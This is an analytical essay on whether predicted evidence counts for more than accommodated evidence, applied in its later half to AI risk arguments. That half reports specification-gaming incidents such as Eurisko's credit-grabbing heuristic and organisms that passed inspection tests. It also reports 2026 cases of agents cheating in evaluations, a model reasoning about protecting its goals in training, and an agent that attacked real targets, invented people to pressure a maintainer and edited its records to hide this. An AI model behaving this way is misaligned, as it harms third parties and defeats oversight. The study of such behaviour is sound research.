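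Both subjects gave the same list, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. But people Maher asked gave the 100th prediction a probability of about one half in the first version and nearly 1 in the second. His explanation is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence that the subject has a reliable way of foreseeing the tosses, while reading back 99 results is no evidence of this. Someone guessing would get all 99 right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts.

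Suppose the experimenter had tossed the coin the day before and locked the results in a safe. A subject who then wrote down all 99 correctly would be just as impressive, even though the results were already known, so the timing of the tosses doesn't explain why people are impressed. Maher's own proof is consistent with this. He first asks whether anyone had observed the evidence when the subject proposed the hypothesis, but in the mathematics he asks whether the evidence had gone into the method that produced the hypothesis. Worrall's reply, *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), argues that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of events matters.

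Maher also describes circumstances in which prediction stops helping. If we knew that the subject was guessing, 99 successes would be no evidence about the 100th toss. Prediction can even count against a hypothesis. Suppose the experimenter tosses the coin 100 times in secret, then shows the subject the first 99 results if the last toss was heads, and asks for predictions if it was tails. Anyone who knows this will conclude that a subject who was asked for predictions and said the last toss was heads is wrong. Prediction matters in the ordinary case because of what it suggests about the subject, so Maher's coin example supports only weak predictivism.

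Marc Lange changed the example in 2001 by making the first 99 tosses alternate perfectly between tails and heads. In this version, one subject predicts the pattern, another only observes it, and both expect it to continue. It seems to make little difference whose expectation we rely on.

| First 99 tosses | Confidence in the 100th if the subject predicted them | Confidence in the 100th if the subject saw them first |
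|---|---|---|
| No visible pattern | Nearly 1 | About one half |
| Perfect alternation | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

Lange concluded that the contrast in Maher's case arises because the list of tosses lacks unity. A jumble of heads and tails looks like an arbitrary conjunction, so success with one part is no reason to trust the next. When someone predicts 99 of the results, we suspect that something we haven't noticed ties the list together, whereas with the alternating tosses the connection is already obvious.

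Unity clearly matters, but Lange's example doesn't show that independence is irrelevant. After 99 perfect alternations, everyone is already almost certain that something is controlling the coin, so a prediction can hardly raise their confidence. It can raise it more when there are only ten tosses. A fair coin will start with tails and alternate for ten tosses about once in a thousand tries. If someone points out the pattern afterwards, it could easily be luck, but most people would suspect the coin if she had announced the pattern beforehand.

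Lange also suggested that accommodation tends to produce arbitrary conjunctions in science. He gave Lorentz's contraction hypothesis as an example, because evidence for the contraction did not support the rest of Lorentz's electrodynamics. The example is questionable, since Lorentz had tried to connect the two.

### Fudging

In defending prediction, Peter Lipton argued that a scientist who has to make a theory accommodate an awkward fact may settle for an assumption that fits poorly with the rest of the theory or with common knowledge. He called this fudging. Defenders of phlogiston did it when they gave phlogiston negative weight. Prediction prevents this because a scientist cannot fudge a theory to suit a result they don't yet know.

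One objection is that other scientists can look for the fudge themselves. If the theory is incoherent, they can mark it down for that, and if it is coherent, they have no reason to care how its author arrived at it. Lipton answered that people are imperfect judges of coherence. A theorist may sincerely think that her new assumption fits in well when it doesn't, so knowing that she accommodated the fact is a useful warning.

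This is a form of weak predictivism, and it applies most to people who cannot judge the theory well for themselves. These include outsiders and, if Lipton is right that theorists overrate the coherence of their own repairs, the theorist herself. She knows better than anyone which facts she struggled to fit, so she is well placed to use the warning.

### Severe tests

Mayo holds that evidence for a hypothesis is good when it comes from a severe test. In a severe test, the evidence fits the hypothesis, and a fit that good would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. Novelty and severity often occur together, but she argues that each can occur without the other.

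She changed her mind about novelty after someone dented her 1976 Camaro. She looked for a nearby car with a tail fin that matched the dent and found one. The police had its driver return to the scene and back into the Camaro again. The fin fitted the dent perfectly and had chips of silver paint on it. Although she had used the dent to find her suspect, it was still excellent evidence against him, because an innocent driver's car was unlikely to match so well.

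The starlight measurements of 1919 were novel on every definition, but Mayo thinks they severely tested only Einstein's claim about the bending of light. General relativity makes many other claims, and it could have passed this test even if those were wrong.

Severity also explains why some uses of data are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found several strong correlations. But suppose a researcher checks 20 unrelated pairs, and each has a 5 percent chance of showing a "significant" correlation by luck. The chance of at least one is

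1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A researcher who tries many hypotheses and reports only the one the data support has put that hypothesis through a very weak test. The same is true of someone who keeps collecting data until she gets the result she wants and then stops.

These cases are a problem for anyone who wants to ignore history altogether. Suppose two researchers report the same correlation from the same data, but one checked only that pair of variables and the other checked 20 pairs. On Mayo's view, their evidence differs in strength, and the difference can't be detected from the hypothesis and the reported data alone. Novelty itself still adds nothing, but we need to know what the researchers did. Mayo admits that there is often no clear way to calculate how much a particular search weakens a test, even in statistics.

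### Can data used to calibrate a climate model also confirm it?

Climate scientists often adjust, or calibrate, their models to match past observations. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, ask whether those same observations can count as evidence for the models. Their example is Willett and colleagues' 2007 study of the rise in humidity near the earth's surface between 1973 and 2003.

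Willett's team compared two versions of a British climate model, one with both natural and human influences and the other with only natural ones. The model supplied the geographical pattern that each kind of influence should produce over time, but not how strongly humidity responds to each. The team estimated these two parameters from the humidity records, getting 1.12 for the human influence and 2.22 for the natural one. Both 95 percent confidence intervals excluded zero. The team concluded that natural influences alone could not explain the records, so the same data had fixed the parameters and favoured one version of the model over the other.

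Steele and Werndl show that using the same observations to calibrate a model and to support it is legitimate on two standard accounts of evidence. For a Bayesian, calibration means updating the probability of each version of a model. If the versions of one model made the observations more likely on the whole than the versions of its rival, the observations support the first model, even though scientists also use them to find its best version. Ordinary significance testing leads to a similar conclusion.

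They also describe a special case in which calibration and confirmation do come apart. Two models each have three free parameters:

First model: z = ax + by + c

Second model: z = dx + ey² + f

Three exact measurements fix all the parameters. If z is 6 when x = 1 and y = 2, 8 when x = 2 and y = 3, and 12 when x = 2 and y = 4, the models become

First model: z = −2x + 4y

Second model: z = (−6x + 4y² + 32) / 7

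Both models fit the first three measurements perfectly. If they started out equally probable, with their probability spread evenly over the same number of versions, they are still equally probable. A fourth measurement, which nobody used to fit the models, gives 10 at x = 3 and y = 4. The first model implies exactly 10 and the second about 11.1, so the new measurement refutes the second.

The example depends on exact measurements. Real measurements contain errors, so they never completely rule out any version of a model. Scientists therefore go on calibrating with each new observation and never reach a point where calibration ends and testing begins.

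Another technique, cross-validation, gives novelty a role without banning double use. Scientists leave out one observation, calibrate the model on the others and see how well it predicts the missing one. They repeat this for every observation and average the errors. Each prediction is tested against an observation that was not used to make it, but every observation is eventually used for both calibration and testing. Cross-validation guards against overfitting, in which a flexible model matches the random errors in its data and so predicts new data badly. In Steele and Werndl's example with six observations, a model with two variables fitted the full set better than a model with one, but its average error in cross-validation was 19.0, compared with 13.8 for the simpler model.

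The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mathias Frisch disagrees with Steele and Werndl and thinks judgments about climate models do display weak predictivism. The wider dispute is partly about what the data are supposed to confirm. The human influence estimated from the humidity records could have been zero but wasn't, so the records tested whether people had affected humidity, though not the assumptions that both versions of the model shared, including the geographical patterns. Worrall could therefore call the support conditional on those assumptions, and Steele and Werndl could still call it confirmation of one version against the other.

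### Judging a theory by its performance

Syrjänen proposes looking at how well a theory predicts instead of asking whether its predictions are novel. He counts anything that follows from the theory as a prediction, whether or not it was already known, and lists four ways a theory can predict well.

- Veridicality is the truth of its predictions.
- Specificity is how much they rule out. It is easy to predict that a planet exists somewhere, harder to say which star it circles, and harder still to give its mass and orbit. Velikovsky correctly predicted that Venus is hot, but this ruled out very little.
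- Scope is how many of the results in its field the theory covers.
- Counterfactual depth is the ability to say what would happen if things were different. A low barometer reading is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. General relativity, by contrast, tells physicists how far light would bend if the sun were twice as heavy.

Syrjänen's main case against novelty comes from geology. In the early 1960s Harry Hess proposed that the sea floor spreads outwards from ocean ridges, and explained this by movements in the mantle, the layer beneath the earth's crust. Later tests confirmed the spreading, which surprised many geologists. Frederick Vine, who helped devise the decisive test, had doubted that anyone would publish the idea. Yet Hess was wrong about the mechanism. Syrjänen argues that when many scientists try many theories over a long period, some false ones are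 bound to have striking successes.

He adds that the surprise depended on accidents. Harold Jeffreys, a leading geophysicist of the time, fiercely opposed the idea that continents move. If Jeffreys had favoured it, Hess's success would have been less surprising, but his mechanism would have been no closer to the truth.

Syrjänen also uses the example against Worrall and Mayo. Hess didn't use the later evidence to fix any parameter, so on Worrall's account that evidence should support Hess's theory unconditionally. The test also looked severe, and Mayo gives little guidance on comparing the severity of tests outside statistics.

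The example proves less than Syrjänen wants. Hess's predictive success did support his true claim that the sea floor spreads. It didn't show that he was right about the mechanism, but an accommodated fact wouldn't have shown that either. Weak predictivists need only say that novelty is a helpful but fallible sign of some other merit.

Syrjänen's four virtues also leave some old problems unsolved. A creationist who follows Gosse can list every known fossil accurately and in detail, which satisfies the first three virtues and fails only on counterfactual depth. Maher's two subjects offer the same list of tosses, which has performed equally well in both cases, so the virtues cannot explain why people trust one subject more. Syrjänen answers that scientists seldom try to predict apparently random events with known odds. He also accepts that a novel prediction can carry modest weight when people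 cannot examine the theory or the evidence properly, which is where weak predictivists would expect it to matter most.

### An advantage for accommodation

Nearly everyone in this debate has asked whether prediction is better than accommodation or merely as good. Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own, because scientists who have made a prediction have a motive to see it come true. They may invent data, leave out awkward results or see what they hope to see. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays, and more than 40 other French scientists reported observing it, although it does not exist. Someone who collects data before forming a hypothesis has no such motive, and can change the hypothesis to fit whatever she finds.

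Accommodated data are therefore more likely to be accurate, other things being equal, and a theory gains more from data that people can trust. Dellsén uses a rule devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for evidence that is less than certain:

New P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not-D) × new P(not-D)

Take the theory whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.36 if the data are certainly right and drops to zero if they are wrong. If we are 98 percent sure of the data when the theory accommodated them, but only 90 percent sure when it predicted them, its probability ends up at about 0.35 after accommodation and 0.32 after prediction.

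Dellsén applies this to climate models. Even a determined sceptic can hardly claim that scientists faked old temperature records to fit models that did not yet exist. Dellsén cites a review of surveys in which about 2 percent of scientists admitted to fabricating or altering data, and 14 percent said they knew of colleagues who had. This advantage disappears if you gathered the data yourself and know they are genuine.

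Syrjänen objects that fraud is generally thought to be rare, and that accommodated findings are often unreliable too, because researchers search data for patterns and find ones that are due to chance. But Dellsén's point doesn't depend on fraud. The chemists who at first confirmed Mendeleev's mistaken weight for tellurium may simply have stopped looking for errors once they had the number they expected.

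Dellsén accepts that prediction has advantages too. He thinks most cases involve both kinds of advantage, with no obvious way to tell which is greater, and that this may be why Brush so often found scientists treating predicted and known facts alike. The suggestion is ingenious but doesn't fit the best-known case very well. The astronomers who measured the deflection of starlight in 1919 were testing someone else's theory, and physicists had little reason to suspect them of skewing the results in Einstein's favour.

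## What had the authors of AI risk arguments already seen?

According to several well-known arguments about AI risk, a capable machine could do exactly what people asked for and still defeat their purpose. Researchers have recorded many cases of this in real programs. Some of the cases are older than the arguments, and some of the writers had read about them, so counting every case as a successful prediction could overstate the arguments' record.

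A citation shows that an author knew of an incident, but authors cite incidents for different reasons. Some only illustrate a point that the author argues for in another way, while others serve as premises, so that the argument would be weaker without them. (Knowing a fact, using it and needing it are separate matters, as they were for Ruth and her craters.)

### What specification gaming is

Specification gaming happens when a system meets the literal objective its designers gave it without doing what they wanted. It happens because designers often can't measure what they want, so they have the system maximise something they can measure. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess. It can earn the reward by cleaning the office or by closing its eyes. The learning procedure favours whatever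 earns the most reward, and the reward doesn't depend on which method the robot uses. The robot can therefore learn to close its eyes without being malicious or understanding what an office is.

The phenomenon has had several names, which makes it harder to trace who knew what. Amodei and his co-authors call it reward hacking. Researchers who breed programs by artificial evolution speak of a misspecified fitness function, which is the score that decides which programs reproduce. When a system tampers with its own measure of success, many writers call it wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats ignored food and pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their brains.

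### Eurisko

The earliest relevant incident comes from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built at Stanford. Eurisko invented concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb), rated their worth on a scale up to 1,000, and used the ratings to guide its work. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, reports that one of the first heuristics it invented, H59, quickly reached a rating of 999. He and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what H59 was doing to justify the rating. They eventually found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's list of discoverers.

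Preventing this was difficult because the heuristics could alter any part of the program, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally put a small amount of code where the heuristics could not change it.

Lenat doesn't date the incident. He conceived Eurisko in 1976, and one of its basic concepts carries a time stamp from April 1979, so H59 probably appeared between then and 1983. Johnson (1984) told the story to general readers in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* and concluded that the heuristic had "learned how to cheat".

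Eurisko also found loopholes that Lenat was glad to have. In July 1981 he entered a fleet it had designed in a national tournament of Traveller, a war game with futuristic ships, and won. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different Eurisko fleet won in 1982. One loophole was in the rule that a hit reduces a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 people become 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and the ship fought as well as before.

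Lenat wrote that the program had mostly found unrealistic loopholes, from which people could learn little about real naval design. But his goal was to win the tournament, so the program did what he wanted, though not what the game's designers intended. Whether this was specification gaming depends on whether we judge the program by his intentions or the designers'.

### Evolved creatures, a bicycle and a radio

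In 1994 Karl Sims published work on virtual creatures made of blocks, whose bodies and control systems he evolved together in a simulated world. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), he tried to evolve walking by scoring each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or a snake-like crawl but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them turning somersaults to travel further. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring. Other creatures swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because errors in the simulated physics gave them free energy. Sims's 1994 paper mentioned the falling and warned that evolving creatures would exploit any bug in the simulated physics.

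Two more cases date from 1997. In a class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row contest on an infinite board. One evolved player began choosing squares an enormous distance away. Its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, so they forfeited the game. In the other case, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Some programs produced forces too large for the simulator to store, so it recorded them as zero and gave a perfect score for a gentle landing.

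The bicycle comes from a 1998 paper by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to prefer the ones that earn reward. Their program had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles near the start.

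Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the program earns one point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and earns 60 points. It then rides away again at no cost, and can repeat this for ever. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid the problem. Leaving aside any discount for delay, designers can choose some measure of progress, Φ, and make the extra reward for each step equal to its change:

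extra reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

Over a complete lap these rewards add up to zero, because the bicycle is back where it started.

The radio dates from 2002, when Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One successful circuit had become a radio receiver, picking up regular signals from a nearby computer instead of generating its own.

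### The organisms that "played dead"

Charles Ofria's digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space, came closest to behaving well only under inspection. According to Lehman and colleagues, he wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent any mutation that made them reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment. If it reproduced faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

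This worked for a while, but then the organisms began to reproduce faster. Ofria discovered that he had been giving them the same inputs in every test. Some had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and reproduced quickly everywhere else.

He then made the test inputs as random as those in the normal environment. This helped, but reproduction still got faster, because the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped them up. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from the task in the normal environment. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking each family line and removing, during the run, any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

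The account is undated, but the incident probably happened around 2001. It involved research on high mutation rates, and Ofria and others published a well-known paper on that subject that year. The story seems to have circulated mainly by word of mouth until 2018.

| Incident | When it happened | When an account appeared in print |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's H59 | Probably 1979–1983 | 1983 |
| Eurisko's Traveller fleets | 1981 and 1982 | By 1983 |
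| Sims's falling creatures | By 1994 | Briefly in 1994, more fully in 2018 |
| The five-in-a-row player | 1997 | 2018, apparently |
| The circling bicycle | By 1998 | 1998 |
| Ofria's organisms | Probably about 2001 | 2018, apparently |
| The radio circuit | By 2002 | 2002 |

The dates in the last column show when any reader could have learned of an incident. Someone with friends in the field might have heard about it years earlier.

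### Wiener in 1960

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in 1960, before any of these incidents. He warned that people who start a machine they can't easily stop must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He wrote that a machine programmed to win a war game under badly chosen rules might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

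Wiener did cite a real program, Arthur Samuel's draughts player, which had learned to beat Samuel. But he used it as evidence that a machine can outdo the person who made it. Samuel wanted the program to win, so it wasn't gaming anything. To illustrate the danger of getting literally what one asks for, Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns.

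### Omohundro and Yudkowsky in 2008

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design will resist being switched off, try to acquire resources and protect their goals from change, unless their designers prevent it. He posted the paper in November 2007 and published it in February 2008. His example was a robot built only to play chess. It can't win games while switched off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

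Omohundro certainly knew about H59. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes Omohundro's account of a "parasite" rule that searched Eurisko for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. His source is less clear. In Lenat's version, the heuristic claims credit for new conjectures as they arise. In Johnson's, it looks through the existing concepts for the best ones, which is closer to what Omohundro describes. Omohundro's reference list also gives a companion paper by Lenat from the same journal volume instead of the one that describes H59. He may have relied on a retelling or misremembered.

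Omohundro mentions the parasite rule, H59, in a passage on counterfeit success, along with forged money and cheating in exams. He thought an advanced AI would work hard to avoid counterfeit success. A chess robot could increase its own count of victories, but if it really valued winning, it would foresee that changing the count wins no games. Eurisko therefore illustrates a weakness he expected better systems to guard against. His argument that they will resist being switched off comes from the economic theory of rational choice and would be the same if Lenat had never found H59.

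Omohundro also explained wireheading without mentioning Eurisko. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used only the chess robot and the rats. This suggests that he didn't need the incident to make the argument, although he had just ten minutes and may have left it out to save time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared in the same year. His main example of a system that learned the wrong thing is a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it does well until the army tries it on new ones. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

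Yudkowsky warned readers that the tank story might not be true, and nobody seems to have found a firm source for it. He used it to illustrate how a system can match all its training examples without learning what its designers meant it to learn. He then applied the point to a hypothetical superintelligence that learns to value human happiness from pictures of smiling faces, and fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. His argument can hardly depend much on a story he doubted, so it is fair to class the story as an illustration.

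It is harder to say whether he had H59 in mind. His earlier paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* discusses Eurisko as a program that modified itself, and Omohundro thanked him for discussing the ideas in *The Basic AI Drives*. So he knew about Eurisko and had good opportunities to hear about H59, but the chapter doesn't show whether the heuristic influenced him.

### Bostrom in 2014

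The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes Eurisko in a table of game-playing programs. The table lists the Traveller victories and the rule changes that followed as a milestone in the history of AI, but doesn't mention the heuristic H59. Bostrom's references include Lenat's 1983 paper, so he had a source for H59 even if he didn't use it.

Bostrom did use the radio circuit. Some people had proposed building AI as a tool that would search for solutions without having goals of its own. Bostrom replied that a powerful search might return a solution its users never intended, and that even simple evolutionary searches already do this. A box headed "Strange solutions from blind search" describes the radio and other evolved circuits. Bostrom presents them as illustrations, but they also serve partly as a premise, because his reply is more convincing if weak searches are already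 known to behave this way.

The book's central argument doesn't use them. Bostrom holds that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, and that most goals give it reasons to preserve itself and gain resources. His best-known examples of an AI obeying an instruction too literally are invented, such as one that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

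Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and people are watching, then turns on them once it is strong enough. Of the early incidents, Ofria's organisms are the closest to this. Bostrom doesn't cite them, and the story apparently wasn't in print yet, but he could still have heard it in conversation.

### Amodei and colleagues in 2016

Amodei and colleagues rely on incidents more than any of the earlier authors did. They cite the radio circuit as an example of an unexpected but formally correct solution. They also mention theoretical work on wireheading, a demonstration in a model environment and studies of feedback loops in online advertising. They infer from the spread of such instances across fields that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem", and they expect it to become more common as systems grow more complex.

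*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses the examples again to answer the objection that each case is just one designer's mistake, which a more competent designer would have avoided. The reply is that the examples point to common causes. For instance, a robot that can observe only part of an office can always be wrong about how clean the office is. This reply would be much weaker without any examples, so here they clearly serve as a premise.

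The list is shorter than "so many different domains" might suggest, since it mixes a physical circuit with theory and a demonstration, but the conclusion is also modest. Amodei and his co-authors mention the risk of badly specified goals in superintelligent agents but set it aside, because they think people can discuss accidents more precisely without it. They also grant that such problems may not occur in the simple systems of their day, or that designers can correct them without much harm.

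| Author | Incident demonstrably known | Work the incident does |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Samuel's draughts player, which is not a case of gaming | Premise, but only for the claim that machines can outdo their makers |
| Omohundro | Eurisko's H59 | Illustration |
| Yudkowsky | The tank story, which may be a legend; H59 is unsettled | Illustration |
| Bostrom | The radio circuit and the Traveller victories; Ofria's organisms are unsettled | Illustration, and arguably a premise in the reply about tool AI |
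| Amodei and colleagues | The radio circuit | Premise for the claim that reward hacking is a general problem |

### The collections of 2018 and 2020

Before 2018 even a specialist might have known only a few of these stories. In his 2014 survey of wireheading, Yampolskiy called examples in machines "very rare", and both of his came from Eurisko. One was H59. In the other, Eurisko began rating the avoidance of errors as highly as making discoveries, and so did nothing for the rest of the night. He counted only systems that interfere with their own goals or rewards, which excludes the bicycle, but he also found few examples because the stories were so scattered.

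Lehman and colleagues collected these stories by asking for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, with the researchers involved as co-authors. They explain that most such stories had been shared only in conversation or as light relief during talks, because a bug that ruins an experiment rarely gets into a scientific paper. They also warn that an outcome can seem obvious once someone has explained it, so readers may underestimate how much it surprised the people who were there.

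The collection shows that specification gaming happens, but not how often, because its organisers chose the best stories and had no reason to ask for experiments in which nothing odd happened. They do report that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often because the researchers selected for something other than what they intended.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began publishing a list of examples on her website in April 2018. The list had about 60 entries by 2020, when she and her colleagues presented it in *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*. It included both the evolved creatures and newer cases from reinforcement learning, and it helped make "specification gaming" a common name for such cases.

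Some entries are more recent than all five risk arguments. In the best known of these, a program learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. OpenAI published that result in December 2016, six months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in an article that Dario Amodei co-wrote.

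## How do the three criteria judge AI risk claims written with that knowledge?

Several findings from 2025 and 2026 could count as successful predictions of these arguments. How much credit the arguments deserve depends partly on what their authors already knew. Amodei and his co-authors built on known incidents, Omohundro mentioned one that his argument didn't need, and Bostrom cited no machine that had behaved well only while people were watching.

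### Exploiting gaps in an objective

Amodei and his co-authors claimed that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem". Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents cheat. An agent is now usually a language model that can run programs, use the internet and work through a task in many steps.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported one such measurement in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Each model had to hack into a simulated computer system, within set limits, to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside those limits or broke a rule to reach the flag by a shortcut. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI tested five models, 475 times each.

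AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating, after checking it against cases that people had found. The search model probably missed some cheating, so AISI treats its rates as minimums. All five models tried to cheat in some runs. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

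In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on more ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google, had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent.

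### Protecting goals

Omohundro described self-protection and the protection of goals as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that a system has a reason to protect its goals because a future version with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones.

Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report something similar in a language model developed in China. While reading transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape later models. For instance, it wrote that a bad action now could be reinforced in training and make similar actions more likely. Højmark and Newman had not tried to produce this reasoning, and the tests did not mention training. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting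 goals that it thought its developers wanted.

This finding bears only on the protection of goals. It says nothing about whether a system will resist being switched off.

### Behaving well under observation

Bostrom described the first stage of his treacherous turn this way: "While weak, an AI behaves cooperatively". Cooperating includes passing tests, since an AI that wanted its freedom would have a reason to pass them.

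The relevant evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, leaving the internet on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

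AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) adds that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested.

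Only the result about newer models looks much like Bostrom's first stage. Mythos 5 often thought it was being tested and attacked anyway, whereas Bostrom's AI would behave well in a test. The attack better fits the claim about exploiting objectives, because the agent was trying to get the flag throughout. The agent did conceal a little by editing the record, but it did this after the attack had started.

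### The verdicts

Each finding can count as a single result or as another case of a general pattern, and the verdicts often depend on which.

| Claim, and the fact offered for it | Temporal novelty | Heuristic novelty | Use-novelty | Essential use-novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming: the cheating rates of 2026 | Novel: nobody had measured them in 2016 | Novel: nobody could have been trying to explain them | Novel | Novel |
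| Gaming: the pattern that systems exploit gaps | Not novel: in print since 1983 | Not novel: it was the problem the authors were writing about | Not novel: known cases served as a premise | Novel for the claim that it can happen, but not for the claim that it is a general problem |
| Goals: GLM-5.3's reasoning | Novel | Novel | Novel | Novel |
| Goals: the pattern that machines protect their goals | Novel, as far as the citations show | Novel: Omohundro had no such case to explain | Novel: he argued from the theory of rational choice | Novel, if his derivation works |
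| Observation: the newer Claude models | Novel | Novel | Novel | Novel |
| Observation: the pattern that systems behave better under inspection | Unsettled: Ofria's organisms did this by about 2001, but apparently nobody published the story until 2018 | Unsettled: it depends on whether Bostrom had heard the story | Novel, as far as the citations show | Novel, if his derivation works |

The rows for single results are all marked "novel" because nobody can know, try to explain or use a result that doesn't exist yet. By that standard, every time another model cheated would count as a new success for the claim about gaming. Lakatos refused to count a second white swan as a new fact, and by the same rule another model cheating isn't a new fact either.

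The early bicycle program had no information about what its designers wanted beyond the reward, whereas AISI's models in 2026 had written rules. In some runs, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it. By Alai's standard of difference in kind, predicting this deserves more credit than predicting another entry on Krakovna's list.

But the same difference weakens the connection to the claim. Amodei and his co-authors were writing about what training rewards, while AISI tested finished models, which received no reward for finding the flag. The cheating follows from the claim only if habits rewarded in training persist afterwards. There is some evidence that they do. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a study of the model o3 by OpenAI and Apollo Research. When human instructions conflicted with what the grading program would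 reward, o3 increasingly chose the rewarded behavior as training went on.

Whether Bostrom's pattern counts as temporally novel also depends on who must not have known about it. In 2014, apparently no one had yet published a report of the pattern in machines, but Gardner's version of the criterion depends on whether Bostrom himself had heard of it.

### Do the claims need the anecdotes?

The claim about gaming can be derived without citing any incident. Training favours whatever raises the measured score, and in some situations that score differs from what the designers want. If the search finds a behaviour that exploits this difference and scores higher than honest work, training will favour it. Wiener reached much the same conclusion in 1960 without citing any machine that had behaved this way.

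The last step carries most of the weight. Suppose each behaviour that a search tries has a small chance *p* of being a loophole that beats honest work. If the search tries *n* unrelated behaviours, the chance of finding at least one loophole is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 10,000, a search that tries 1,000 behaviours has about a 10 percent chance of finding one, and a search that tries 100,000 is almost certain to find one. This is a good reason to expect stronger optimisers to game their objectives more, as long as designers don't close loopholes faster than the search grows.

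However, the argument doesn't determine *p*. If loopholes were one in a trillion, the same reasoning would be valid and nobody would need to worry. In 2016 the best reason to think loopholes were much more common was that people kept finding them by accident. The anecdotes were therefore unnecessary to support the claim that systems *can* game their objectives, but they or similar evidence were needed to support the claim that this is a general problem. As with Ruth's craters, the fact supports the claim through a premise that is easy to overlook.

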